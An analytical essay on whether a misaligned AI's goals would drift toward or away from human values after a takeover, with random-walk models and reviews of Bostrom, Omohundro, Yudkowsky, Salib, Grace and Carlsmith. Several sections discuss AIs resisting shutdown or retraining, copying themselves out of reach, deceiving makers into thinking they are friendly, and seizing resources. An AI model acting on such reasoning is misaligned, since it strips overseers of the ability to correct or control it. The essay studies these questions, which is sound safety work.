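# Whether a misaligned AI's values would drift toward or away from human-compatible goals

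## What value drift is and what counts as human-compatible

Value drift is change over time in the final goals of an agent or a line of successor agents. A person's values drift over a lifetime, and a government's over centuries. In the study of AI risk, the idea matters most if a misaligned AI gains control that humans cannot reverse (a takeover) and its goals then keep changing. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers or people generally would endorse. Writers disagree about whether the changes would bring such an AI's goals closer to ones people could live with, take them further away, or have no consistent direction.

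Suppose engineers train an AI to run paper clip factories and reward it for every clip. During training it earns its reward by bending wire, and it comes to care about bending metal into clips. It takes control of the world's industry and weapons, then builds a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips in moulds earns more reward, and it comes to care about casting. Its own successor may care about something else again. None of these goals concerns people. The bending and casting machines come from the law professor Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), which doesn't include the takeover. Salib adds that words such as "care" and "want" can be metaphors, because the system only has to act as if it had such states.

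### How goals change

The change from bending to casting comes from an error in training. An AI learns a goal that matches the reward during training but later stops matching it, which alignment researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib recounts an experiment in which an AI was rewarded only for opening locked chests, each of which took one key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Copying faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, can also alter a goal, but they are much easier to prevent.

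An agent's goals can also shift when everything works as designed, because it has to learn. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a report on how durable values could become, points out that an AI acting in the world must keep learning facts and updating its rules of thumb. This need not change its goals if they are stored in a separate component. But human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AI's values are like that, new experience might change them. The concepts behind a goal can shift too. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting people may have to decide whether a digital copy of a brain is a person, and its original goal may not settle the question.

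An agent can also change its final goals on purpose, which is called deliberate revision. The form that matters most for the dispute is reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own values by standards it already holds. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates willing change with someone who does not much like children now but decides to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

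Selection can make some values more common without changing any individual's values, because the holders of those values multiply or last longer. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which brought large groups together, favoured hierarchical organisation, and so probably shifted values away from egalitarianism. In the paper clip case, an AI that spends its resources on making paper clips could lose ground to a rival that spends everything on growth, but only if it has rivals. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any new technology would let a weak faction overtake a dominant coalition with any number of loyal AIs, whatever values the technology favoured.

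### Why an agent would guard its goals

An agent has reason to resist most of these changes because it judges them by its current goals. In a 2008 talk, Steve Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) imagined an agent that loves books being turned into one that burns them, by a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. By the agent's original goals, this is about the worst thing that could happen, since it would now work against them. Omohundro therefore expected AIs to preserve their utility functions, which score outcomes by how desirable they are. He also expected them to think hard before modifying themselves at all, since a subtle mistake would spoil their whole future as judged by their current goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" to mean tendencies like these, which will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

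Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, since an intelligent agent constantly changes its subgoals as it learns. He thinks it is more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any one copy to survive as long as something with its goals does. Salib applies the point to present-day systems in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He argues that because developers switch off or retrain misaligned models, and both outcomes are bad by the model's current goals, the model has an incentive to resist or to copy itself out of reach.

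Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions. An agent might adopt a taste for retribution even at a loss to itself, and show that it has done so, to deter attackers. It might come to value keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. It might change its goals to satisfy other people's preferences about them, when that is worthwhile. It may drop a part of its utility function that takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to matter, or it may have a final goal about what its own goals should be, such as becoming compassionate. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later Omohundro paper from Self-Aware Systems, adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

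Most of these reasons depend on there being others to impress, repay or fear. An AI that rules alone has few such parties, so after a takeover the remaining reasons are storage costs and goals about its own goals, though bargains made before the takeover could still bind it. Haggstrom (2020) announced a paper with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that works through cases of this kind. In one, an AI that wants paper clips would have done best to keep its goals and trick people into thinking it was friendly enough to be allowed to become smarter. Instead it really changes its goals, and by the time it could turn everyone into paper clips, it no longer wants to. The case shows that an AI could change its values toward people out of self-interest, but it does so while people still have something to offer.

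### Copies and error correction

An agent that wants to keep its goals may still fail to. Human rulers who wanted their projects to last died, and their heirs had different goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove much of this difficulty. An AGI need not age, and a ruler could store its whole mind, along with everything it would need to judge a new situation, which text never allowed. The stored mind could answer questions about dilemmas that new technology raises, as the Bible's writers no longer can.

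An AI's values can last because they are stored digitally. If the AI keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority version, the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. For example, if each copy of a bit independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong between checks, the majority is wrong about three times in a million with three copies and about once in a hundred million with five. Computation can be protected in the same way, by splitting the work into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a computation of *w* operations, the redundant hardware need grow only in proportion to log(*w*), so the total work is proportional to *w* log(*w*). Copies on the same computer don't fail independently if a meteor hits it, so the AI would also need to keep copies in many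 distant places. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe the values out.

All of this protects stored information, but it doesn't prevent drift that comes from correct processing, that is, from learning. To manage that drift, Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting AIs often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds, so that effectively random drift cancels out. An institution that feared change enough could stop its AIs from doing philosophy, or halt technological development altogether. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI would make it feasible to hold a wide range of values steady for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

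They call the parts about storing information and fending off disruption solid, but they are less sure that the AIs would stay faithful, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also assume that somebody has learned to give AIs the intended goals, and they explicitly set aside worlds after an AI takeover, so extending their conclusion to a misaligned AI in power is a further step. The storage argument still applies, because a backup of the wire-bending AI is as easy to keep as any other backup. The difficulty arises when the AI tries to become smarter than its backup.

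### Drift first, freezing later

An agent's values freeze when it becomes able to keep them from changing further and does so. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described drift followed by freezing. In what he took to be the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. It makes changes that are net improvements "but may introduce value drift". Eventually it gets smart enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications, "at which point its values freeze (forever)". He contrasted this with an AI that never makes a change that could alter its values and whose guarantees survive a billion self-modifications in a row.

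Yudkowsky stated the sequence without arguing for it. The reasons for guarding goals and the possibility of error correction support its later half well. If both halves are right, drift is temporary, and what matters is where the values stand when it ends. The first successor that learns to freeze its values locks them in, and it would have no reason to go back. For example, an AI that values casting would protect that value, even if its ancestor valued bending and would have objected.

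The haphazard stage is easier to doubt, because Omohundro expected a self-modifying system to be very careful, and an AI that understands why goals are worth protecting might not take risks with them.

### An AI that declines to improve itself

Salib takes that doubt further. He argues that an AI considering whether to build a stronger successor is in much the same position as humans considering whether to build a stronger AI, because it cannot be sure what the result will aim at, and the result could destroy it. What the AI would do depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing this risk, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. Salib thinks this order is likely, because seeing the risk is easier than doing advanced machine-learning research, and aligned ways of building a capable AI are probably a small part of all the ways. If so, an AI at roughly human level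 would stop improving itself, work on alignment, and resume only when it could pass its goals on safely.

Most of this argument rests on the risk that goals change, particularly through goal misgeneralization. Giving the successor the same reward does not help, as the casting machine example shows. The AI also cannot simply copy its actual goals into the successor, because training has spread them over billions of parameters that it may not be able to read. A smaller part of the argument would hold even if goals passed on perfectly. If the first AI has the goal of bending as much metal as possible *itself*, an exact copy has the same goal for itself, so the two compete. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens in the world.

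The argument is weakest for improvements that don't obviously put an AI's goals at risk, such as buying faster chips. Salib answers that a much faster mind would face different problems and might form new priorities, which is possible but much more speculative than the case about retraining. He also grants that humans may increase capabilities regardless of what the AIs prefer. A commenter in the forum thread *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively…* expects AI to be able to take over before it can build a stronger AI that perfectly shares its values, and expects developers to have their AIs improve themselves anyway.

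If an AI did take over at that stage, nobody would be left to force it to keep improving itself. It could follow Salib's advice and wait, and its values would then stay close to what they were at the takeover. It could also continue improving itself, out of carelessness or fear of a rival, and its values would drift. How much drift to expect depends heavily on which it does, and Salib's reasoning makes waiting more likely than Yudkowsky's sequence suggests.

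### Three senses of human-compatible

Whether drift could end well depends on what counts as well. People use "human-compatible" in senses of very different strictness:

1. Humans survive. The wire-bending AI might keep ten thousand people in a sealed reserve as a curiosity and turn the rest of the planet over to metalwork.
2. Humans live decent lives. The AI might leave the Earth to its inhabitants, with food, medicine and the running of their own affairs, and take everything beyond it for wire.
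3. The future is mostly great by human lights. Most of the matter and energy within reach would go to whatever people would value most after informed thought, with perhaps a little set aside for wire.

An AI can meet the first standard without caring about people, if it gives up little by leaving them alone or finds them useful. The third requires a close match of values, and some writers hold that even a small mismatch would lose almost everything of value (the claim of value fragility). So an argument that drift could lead to goals under which humans survive does not show that it could lead to a great future.

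Timing also matters: for anyone now living, drift toward human-compatible goals helps only if it happens before an AI takes over, or soon after under an AI that has so far had some other reason to let people live. Bostrom's paper explains why even an AI with an apparently harmless goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, could be deadly. In many situations it would have reason to gather unlimited resources and to remove potential threats to itself and its goals. If it did so in its first years, drift toward kindness ten thousand years later would come too late for the people alive at the time. The AI might then recreate humans from stored records, which could matter a great deal to the value of the future but would not bring back the people it had killed.

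### Where the values might go

The simplest view is that drift is a random walk, in which an AI's values change in many small steps with no preferred direction. These steps move through value space, the set of all goals an agent could have, with distances defined between them. If human-compatible goals occupy only a tiny part of this space, an AI that starts outside that part will almost certainly still be outside it when its values stop changing.

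On other views, some part of value space is an attractor, a state that a changing system tends toward from many starting points. Language models begin by learning to predict mostly human-written text, and that training may leave a pull toward human values that later changes do not erase. Reflection might create an attractor instead, if different minds that examine their values carefully tend to reach similar conclusions. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, can add that a capable enough mind might discover those truths and act on them. Finnveden and colleagues allow that philosophically ambitious institutions might all converge in this way. They add that their claim that many different values could be locked in would then hold only for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions.

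Competition among AIs would also push value drift toward whatever values help the AIs that hold them grow and survive, and those values might not include any place for humans.

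## The case that drift never reaches human values

The pessimistic view is that drift is a random walk and would almost never reach human values. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Value space is vast. An agent could have any of an enormous number of final goals, and high intelligence rules out few of them.
2. Human values are a small and intricate target. Only a tiny part of value space holds goals whose pursuit would make a future that people would call good, and most near misses lie outside it.
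3. The starting point is alien. The AI that takes over has goals a long way from that part.
4. Nothing steers the drift. A change in the AI's goals is no more likely to lead toward human values than in any other direction.
5. So the AI's values will almost certainly never arrive.

The argument depends most on the claim that nothing steers the drift. If something drew an AI's values toward human ones, as gravity draws rainwater to the sea, a larger value space would delay their arrival but not prevent it. Without such a pull, the odds depend on the other three premises. The space of possible values must be vast, because an AI that kept changing goals at random among only ten would soon have tried them all. Human values must be intricate, so that getting close doesn't count, and the AI's starting values must be alien, so that it isn't already there or one step away.

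Undirected drift is also more likely to take an AI's values out of a match with human values than into one, since most possible changes lead out. To end up with human values, the AI would have to reach them and then prevent the next change. By the same reasoning, an AI that started with human values and drifted freely would lose them. The odds of drifting into human values and staying there are small, but how small depends on how many ways values can vary and how far they move at each step.

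### A future without boredom

The best-known case that human values are a small target is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human morals in detail. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but he thinks that is what happens if the inheritance succeeds. If it fails, he expects the future to be dull.

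Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the single best experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out in space as it can reach. Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also describes the reverse, a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he doesn't know whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every one would be.

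Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily see endless repetition as pointless. In his view, an agent has reason to try new things only while it is still likely to find something better. After that, it does best by its own goals if it repeats the best option it has found, and he thinks most possible goal-pursuing agents would do this. Humans want novelty for its own sake because natural selection turned a useful means into an end.

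He argues that changing values for the better requires a standard of what is better, and that the standard humans would use exists only in human brains. Once a mind has lost that standard, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". So if an AI loses boredom as its values drift, it has no reason to restore it later and could regain it only by luck.

These examples best support the claim that few goals are human-compatible when "human-compatible" means that the future is mostly great by human standards. They are much weaker evidence that few goals would let humans survive, since many more goals might allow that.

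### Why nearly right values could be worth little

Value fragility is the claim that if any two agents, including two humans, have slightly different values and one optimises the future very intensely for its own, the result will be worth little by the other's. The claim normally applies in both directions, so a misaligned AI would value a future run by humans as little as humans would value one run by the AI. This gives the AI a further reason to want control, although an AI that could take over easily might do so for a small gain even if value is not fragile.

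In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Suppose a slightly wrong copy of the true values mostly agrees with them about the futures an ordinary agent can bring about. A weak agent that uses the copy to pick the best of these futures will probably pick something good. A very powerful agent searches a vastly larger set of futures, most of them unlike any on which the copy and the true values agreed. If the agreement breaks down there, a top score on the copy gives no information about the true score. The best estimate of the true score is then the average over the whole set, which is close to zero because a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people.

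Carlsmith borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which utilitarians and religious moralists agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious view would have everyone singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The two moral systems agree in familiar cases because people developed both to fit those cases.

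Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that it doesn't limit which differences in values count. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine, and by Yudkowsky's examples they would destroy nearly all value if they had enough power. The same logic applies to one person over time, because reading a book or falling in love slightly changes a person's values. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans with that much power would create a far better future than one full of paper clips. If he is right, either people's values converge when they reflect, or some small differences are harmless. In the second case, some AIs with slightly wrong values might do well too.

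An AI that accepted the fragility argument would have a further reason to freeze its values early, because even slight drift could lead its successor to create a future that is nearly worthless by the AI's present goals. If it did freeze them, the pessimist would need to show only that the AI's values started out alien and that human-compatible values are a small fraction of possible values.

### Human values drift as well

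Carlsmith's essay responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who accuses writers on AI risk of treating AIs as a uniquely foreign threat. Yudkowsky complains that AIs' values will be too different from ours, and Hanson answers that, by default, future humans' values will be too.

The argument is that over the centuries, people's values have moved further and further from those of any given earlier period, in what looks like a random walk with no obvious limit. Individuals change their minds, whole cultures shift together, and power passes between groups that want different things. Values have also tended to change faster when society did, so rapid technological growth could bring many generations' worth of drift in a few decades. Anyone who cares much less about other people's values the more distant they are should then expect the far future to be very wrong by their own standards, with or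 without a misaligned AI. Human nature offers limited protection, because culture already allows humans a very wide range of values and genetic engineering could widen it.

History offers mixed evidence that nothing steers drift. Since the Enlightenment, many societies have moved toward wider moral concern and more equality, and away from religion. That looks more like a trend than a random walk, though changing economic conditions might explain it as well as better moral thinking does. Shared genes also give nearly all humans some taste for fairness, company and approval, and these tastes have limited how far cultures drift. An AI that lacked them could drift further than any human society has.

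### Repairing flaws by its own standards

Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that nothing steers an AI's goals, because reality corrects beliefs but not goals. An AI with false beliefs about steel will see its bridges fall down and learn from it, but an AI that wants something odd can get exactly what it wants without ever seeing a sign that it has made a mistake. Yudkowsky writes that there are "unbounded degrees of freedom" in choosing a utility function.

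In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (2025), part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against the common hope that a smart enough AI would correct its bad goals. They expect that AIs will eventually be able to rewrite themselves, and probably will, but that each AI would fix whatever *it* considers a flaw. Some people do become kinder as they grow wiser, but a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just be more dangerous. Drug addiction shows how one bad change to oneself can lead to another.

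When wise people feel torn between spite and harmony, they may tend to choose harmony. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's inner conflicts would be between stranger things, such as whatever makes a chatbot inflame a user's psychosis and whatever makes it hallucinate, and that the AI would settle them using other drives that are just as strange. So they see no reason to think its preferences about its own preferences would be kinder than its preferences about the world, and an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either.

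Self-repair could even remove human-like values that an AI gained in training. An AI that happened to start with something like human curiosity might, on reflection, replace it with a more efficient calculation of what each piece of information is worth, making a future full of interesting things less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea of tricking an AI into believing that it is good at heart so that it will make itself good. Turning alien goals into humane ones is hard, and an AI able to do it would probably notice the trick.

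In this argument, the AI's own standards guide each repair it makes to itself, so the changes aren't random. The pessimist needs to claim only that nothing guides them toward human values, which is easier to defend than the claim that nothing guides them at all. But the argument depends on the AI starting out alien. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AIs by default lack all of the machinery behind human motivation. If a model picked up some of that machinery from human writing, its ideas of what counts as a flaw might be partly human, and self-repair could then improve its values.

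### Learned values and forgotten noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong sort of error. Deleting boredom removes a whole component of value, so we learn little from it about the smaller errors she expects from a system that learns values from a large amount of data. She compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so faces are fragile by Yudkowsky's standard too, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace guesses that in 2009, writing values down seemed closer to the plan for giving them to an AI. She once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but she thinks developers could make such failures rare.

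She also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on chance events along the way. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other humans. She can't think of a small, learnable difference in values that would be a disaster. She doubts that the universe would be worthless if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy.

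If Grace is right, the target of human-compatible values is larger than the pessimist thinks, and ordinary training might put an AI inside it or close to it. But she makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its makers want until it can pursue its own, which could be almost anything. A misaligned AI that has already taken control is much more likely than a typical AI to be of this kind. Her objection therefore weakens the claim that the target is small more than the claim that the AI starts far from it.

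The main reply is that learned concepts can fail at extremes. A face generator produces typical faces because it imitates the photographs it learned from, but an AI with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, the simple method produces noise and strange fine patterns that nobody would recognise. A network can learn to tell faces from other things and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face, and an AI's idea of the perfect future might go wrong in the same way. Imitation is also a limited way to build an AI that outdoes humans, because there are no examples of superhuman work to copy.

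Grace's side answers that nobody has to run a network that way. Some image generators use a second network to guide them toward better pictures, and moderate guidance works well. In similar systems that make plans, stronger guidance produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. So the face analogy favours Grace if the AI optimises moderately, and the pessimist if it doesn't.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "slightly". Suppose people could score every possible future from 0 to 100, and the AI's scores never differed from theirs by more than 1 point. If the AI picked the future it scored highest, people would score that future at most 2 points below the best one, because the AI could overrate its choice by 1 point and underrate the best by 1. This holds however hard the AI optimises. Now suppose the AI's scores are exactly right for almost every future, but it gives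 100 to a ruined world where faked camera footage shows everyone happy. If no other future the AI can reach scores 100, it will choose the ruined world.

Grace's examples involve small errors everywhere, while the case for fragility depends on rare, large ones like the faked footage. Training that rewards an AI for what looks good to people could plausibly produce such errors, since the people giving the rewards would see the same footage. Goals that are close together in the AI's internal representation might also seem far apart to people, or the reverse, so a small drift step in that representation could be an enormous change by human standards.

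### How hard the AI would optimise

Even a half-hearted effort to make paper clips produces very little that people value, so fragility doesn't require extreme optimisation in that case. But a clip-making goal is very far from human values, so the example is little evidence about near misses. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might end up with slightly odd versions of those ideas. If it pursued them moderately, it might behave much as its makers intended, and the differences might become serious only if it pursued them to the limit. The closer an AI's values are to human ones, the more the pessimist's argument depends on extreme optimisation.

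The usual reason to expect a misaligned AI to want ever more resources is Bostrom's point that they help with almost any goal, even calculating pi. That assumes the AI would keep getting more of what it wants as its resources grow, and that it cares about the distant future as much as the present. An AI might instead get 99% of what it wants from one planet. It might also have rules about how it may act, or care mostly about the next few years. Carlsmith mentions a hope that people's selfish wants will eventually be satisfied and leave room for more generous ones, and he asks why an AI's wants couldn't be satisfied too. An AI with both modest and unlimited goals would be less reassuring, because it would end up using most of its resources for the unlimited ones, even if they were a small part of what it cared about.

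Grace doubts that strong optimisation is the default. Perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real agent falls short of it, some by a wide margin. She imagines a system built from a huge number of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house but never looks for a strange new way to do it or tries to make itself more consistent. She also thinks buyers would often prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

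Both doubts are reasonable for AIs in general, but they are weaker for an AI that has taken over the world, because it has already found and used a drastic new route to its goal. A takeover doesn't prove that the AI wants every galaxy, though. It might have taken over to avoid being shut down, and otherwise want very little.

Even an AI that pursued its goals to the limit could leave something for people if it cared a little about how things went by human standards, especially if its other goals were easy to satisfy. A pessimist would answer that undirected drift could erase this concern like any other. Dividing power among several AIs with different odd goals doesn't obviously help either, since people gain nothing if one AI makes paper clips and another makes staples.

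### What the rival views deny

All the rival views are compatible with a vast space of possible values. People who rely on human-written training data deny that the AI's starting values are alien, and many of them also deny that nothing steers the drift. People who put their hopes in reflection or moral facts deny only the second claim, so they can accept a very alien start. People who expect competition to decide the outcome also think something steers the drift, but they can still conclude that it never reaches human values.

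Others deny that the target is small. Grace denies this even when the target is a future that is great by human standards. More often, people deny it when the target is human survival, arguing that an AI could leave people alive without sharing much of what they care about.

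## What a random walk in value space does, with numbers

We can use the mathematics of random walks to estimate how likely undirected drift is to reach human values. The estimate depends on inputs such as how many independent ways an AI's values can vary and how far they move with each change. Nobody has measured these, so the numbers here are illustrations. They are useful mainly for showing which inputs change the answer enormously and which hardly affect it.

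### Distance from a target

The simplest model describes an AI's final goals as a list of *d* numbers, each giving the strength of one concern, such as paper clips, novelty or the welfare of people. The list marks a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Each change to the AI nudges every number up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. Human values, or any other goals of interest, sit at a fixed point a distance *R* from the start. After *n* changes, the average squared distance from that point is

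*R*² + *n* × *d* × *s*²

so it grows with every change. Imagine someone who stands 10 km from a town and walks 1 km in a random direction. Walking straight toward the town leaves them 9 km away, and walking straight away from it leaves them 11 km away. The squares of 9 and 11 are 81 and 121, which average 101. Walking sideways also gives 101, by Pythagoras. Every pair of opposite directions has the same average, which is 1 more than the original 100.

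For an AI that starts far away, this effect is small. Suppose *d* is 100, *s* is 0.01 and *R* is 10. A hundred changes raise the average squared distance from 100 to 101, so the distance grows from 10 to about 10.05. After ten thousand changes, it is about 14.

The formula holds for every fixed point, so undirected drift also carries the AI away from paper clips and from whatever it wanted at the start. A pessimist can use this model to argue that drift has no preferred direction, but not that it makes an AI's goals worse. The formula also describes only the average, so an unusual path might still reach human-compatible goals.

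### The chance of ever arriving

An AI may not need to match people on all *d* concerns. Suppose that *k* of them must be right, in the sense that the AI's values must come within a distance *e* of the target in those *k* dimensions, while the other concerns can take any strength. If the changes are small and numerous, the path closely resembles Brownian motion, which Mörters, in *Sample path properties of Brownian motion*, describes as the large-scale picture of a particle moving randomly "without making very big jumps". The chance that Brownian motion ever gets within *e* of the target, starting from a distance *R*, is a standard result that Bielefeld University's *Homework Assignment 2* (2014) asks students to prove:

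- 1 if *k* is 1 or 2
- (*e*/*R*)ᵏ⁻² if *k* is 3 or more

Suppose a random walk starts at distance *R* = 10 from the center of a target of radius *e* = 1, inside a much larger boundary centered on the same point. In one dimension, the walk reaches the target before the boundary 91% of the time if the boundary is at 100, and 99% of the time if it is at 1,000. In two dimensions, the same boundaries give 50% and 67%, and the figure slowly approaches 100% as the boundary moves outward. In three dimensions, it is 9% with the boundary at 100 and never rises above 10%, however far away the boundary is.

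These odds come from a quantity whose average stays constant as the path moves. The quantity is the distance from the target's centre in one dimension, the logarithm of that distance in two, and the distance raised to the power 2 − *k* in *k* ≥ 3 dimensions. Because the average is constant, the starting value determines the odds of reaching the target before the boundary. As the boundary moves outward, the distance and its logarithm there grow without limit, so the chance of reaching the boundary first shrinks toward zero. In three or more dimensions the quantity approaches zero instead, and some paths never reach the target.

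The chance of ever arriving falls very quickly as the number of constraints rises, unless the AI starts close to the target:

| Concerns that must be right (*k*) | *e*/*R* = 0.1 | *e*/*R* = 0.5 | *e*/*R* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total number of dimensions, *d*, doesn't appear in the formula. If an AI had a million separate concerns and only two had to be right, drift would eventually bring those two into line, although the average wait would be infinite because some paths take extremely long to get there. If it had twelve concerns and ten had to be right, the chance of drift ever bringing those ten into line, starting from *e*/*R* = 0.1, would be one in a hundred million. So the pessimist's premise that human values are intricate matters much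 more than the premise that value space is vast.

The last step to the target shows most clearly why constraints matter so much. Suppose the AI's values are one step's length from the target. A step in a random direction brings them closer only if it points within 60 degrees of the direction of the target. In two dimensions a third of all directions do, in three dimensions a quarter, and in a hundred dimensions fewer than one in a million.

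Values that start on target also tend to drift off it. The Bielefeld sheet gives a formula for the average time Brownian motion takes to leave a ball. Starting from the centre, this is *e*²/(*ks*²) changes, or 1,000 changes if *e* = 1, *k* = 10 and *s* = 0.01. In all the time that follows, the values would spend on average only about 250 more changes inside the target. If Hanson is right that human values wander too, the same calculation applies to the values of people's descendants.

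### Traits that are either right or wrong

In the model so far, a concern can grow stronger forever, which seems implausible for real values. If value space is bounded, the path can't escape and must keep coming back. A simple bounded version gives the AI *k* yes-or-no traits, such as whether it gets bored with repetition or whether it cares if its discoveries are real. Each change picks one trait at random and resets it with a fair coin. Mathematicians call this a random walk on a hypercube, and physicists call it the Ehrenfest urn model, in which balls move at random between two urns.

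In the long run every combination of traits is equally common, so the AI has all *k* traits right a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the time. With 20 traits, that is about one millionth of the time. About 74% of the time, it has between 8 and 12 of them right.

The walk settles into this pattern quickly. *Functions of random walks on hyperplane arrangements* (2009) gives a time of about ½ *k* log *k* changes, or 30 changes for 20 traits. Finding the one combination with every trait right takes far longer, a little over two million changes on average. Even if an AI already has 19 of the 20 traits right, its next change has only a one in twenty chance of correcting the last trait, and otherwise it loses one it had right.

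A long walk that hasn't reached its target doesn't shorten the expected remaining wait. Peixoto (1992), in *Aproximação do Equilíbrio e Tempos Exponenciais para o Passeio Aleatório no Hipercubo*, proved that as the number of traits grows, the time until the walk first returns to a given point, suitably rescaled, approaches an exponential distribution. Ben Arous and Gayrard, in *Elementary potential theory on the hypercube*, give conditions under which the same is true of the time to reach a large class of target sets. With an exponential distribution, which also describes the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, the expected remaining wait is the same however long one has waited. After a million changes without success, an AI would therefore have about the same expected wait ahead of it as it had after the first thousand.

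In this model, the AI's values eventually reach human ones and then move away again, so the outcome depends on where they are when they freeze. If they freeze at a random late time, the chance that all k traits match human ones is 2⁻ᵏ. If they freeze after only a few changes, the AI keeps most of the traits it started with.

An AI with almost any goals would have the same reason to freeze them as an AI with human values, and it would probably get the opportunity before drift reached human values. If instead only an AI with human values would choose to freeze them, drift would be certain to reach those values given enough time, and would then stop.

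The odds also depend heavily on how many of the 20 traits must be right. If all 20 must be, the long-run share is one in a million. It rises to one in 50,000 if 19 are enough, 2% if 15 are enough, and 25% if 12 are enough. If human survival needs far fewer of the traits than a great future does, the same drift could leave a reasonable chance of survival but almost no chance of a great future.

### Adding a pull

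To add a pull, suppose that the coin isn't fair, and that a trait comes out human-like with probability *p* each time it is reset. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate textbook, sets a modification of this kind as an exercise. The number of right traits then follows a binomial distribution with *p* in place of one half, and the long-run chance that all *k* are right is *p*ᵏ:

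| Chance that each trait is human-like (*p*) | 5 traits | 20 traits | 100 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no pull) | 3% | 0.0001% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

With 20 traits, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the AI more than 100,000 times as likely to get them all right, but it still fails about seven times out of eight. For an even chance of getting all *k* traits right, each can fail only about 0.7/*k* of the time, which is 3.4% with 20 traits and 0.7% with 100. Optimists therefore need to show that something pulls an AI's values in a human direction, and that either the pull is very reliable or many of the traits are dispensable.

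With or without a pull, the starting values stop mattering once every trait has been reset at least once, which takes 72 changes on average with 20 traits. A reliable pull toward human-compatible values can therefore overcome even a very alien start, but only if the AI keeps changing for long enough before its values freeze.

The same idea works for concerns that vary in strength. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, each change adds random noise and also removes a fixed fraction of the distance to an attractor, so the pull back grows with distance. Eventually the noise and the pull balance, and each coordinate varies around the attractor with a constant spread. If the pull removes a small fraction *θ* of the distance at each change, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation *s*, the spread is about *s*/√(2*θ*). With *d* coordinates, the typical distance from the attractor is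 the spread multiplied by √*d*, so in 100 dimensions it is ten times the spread.

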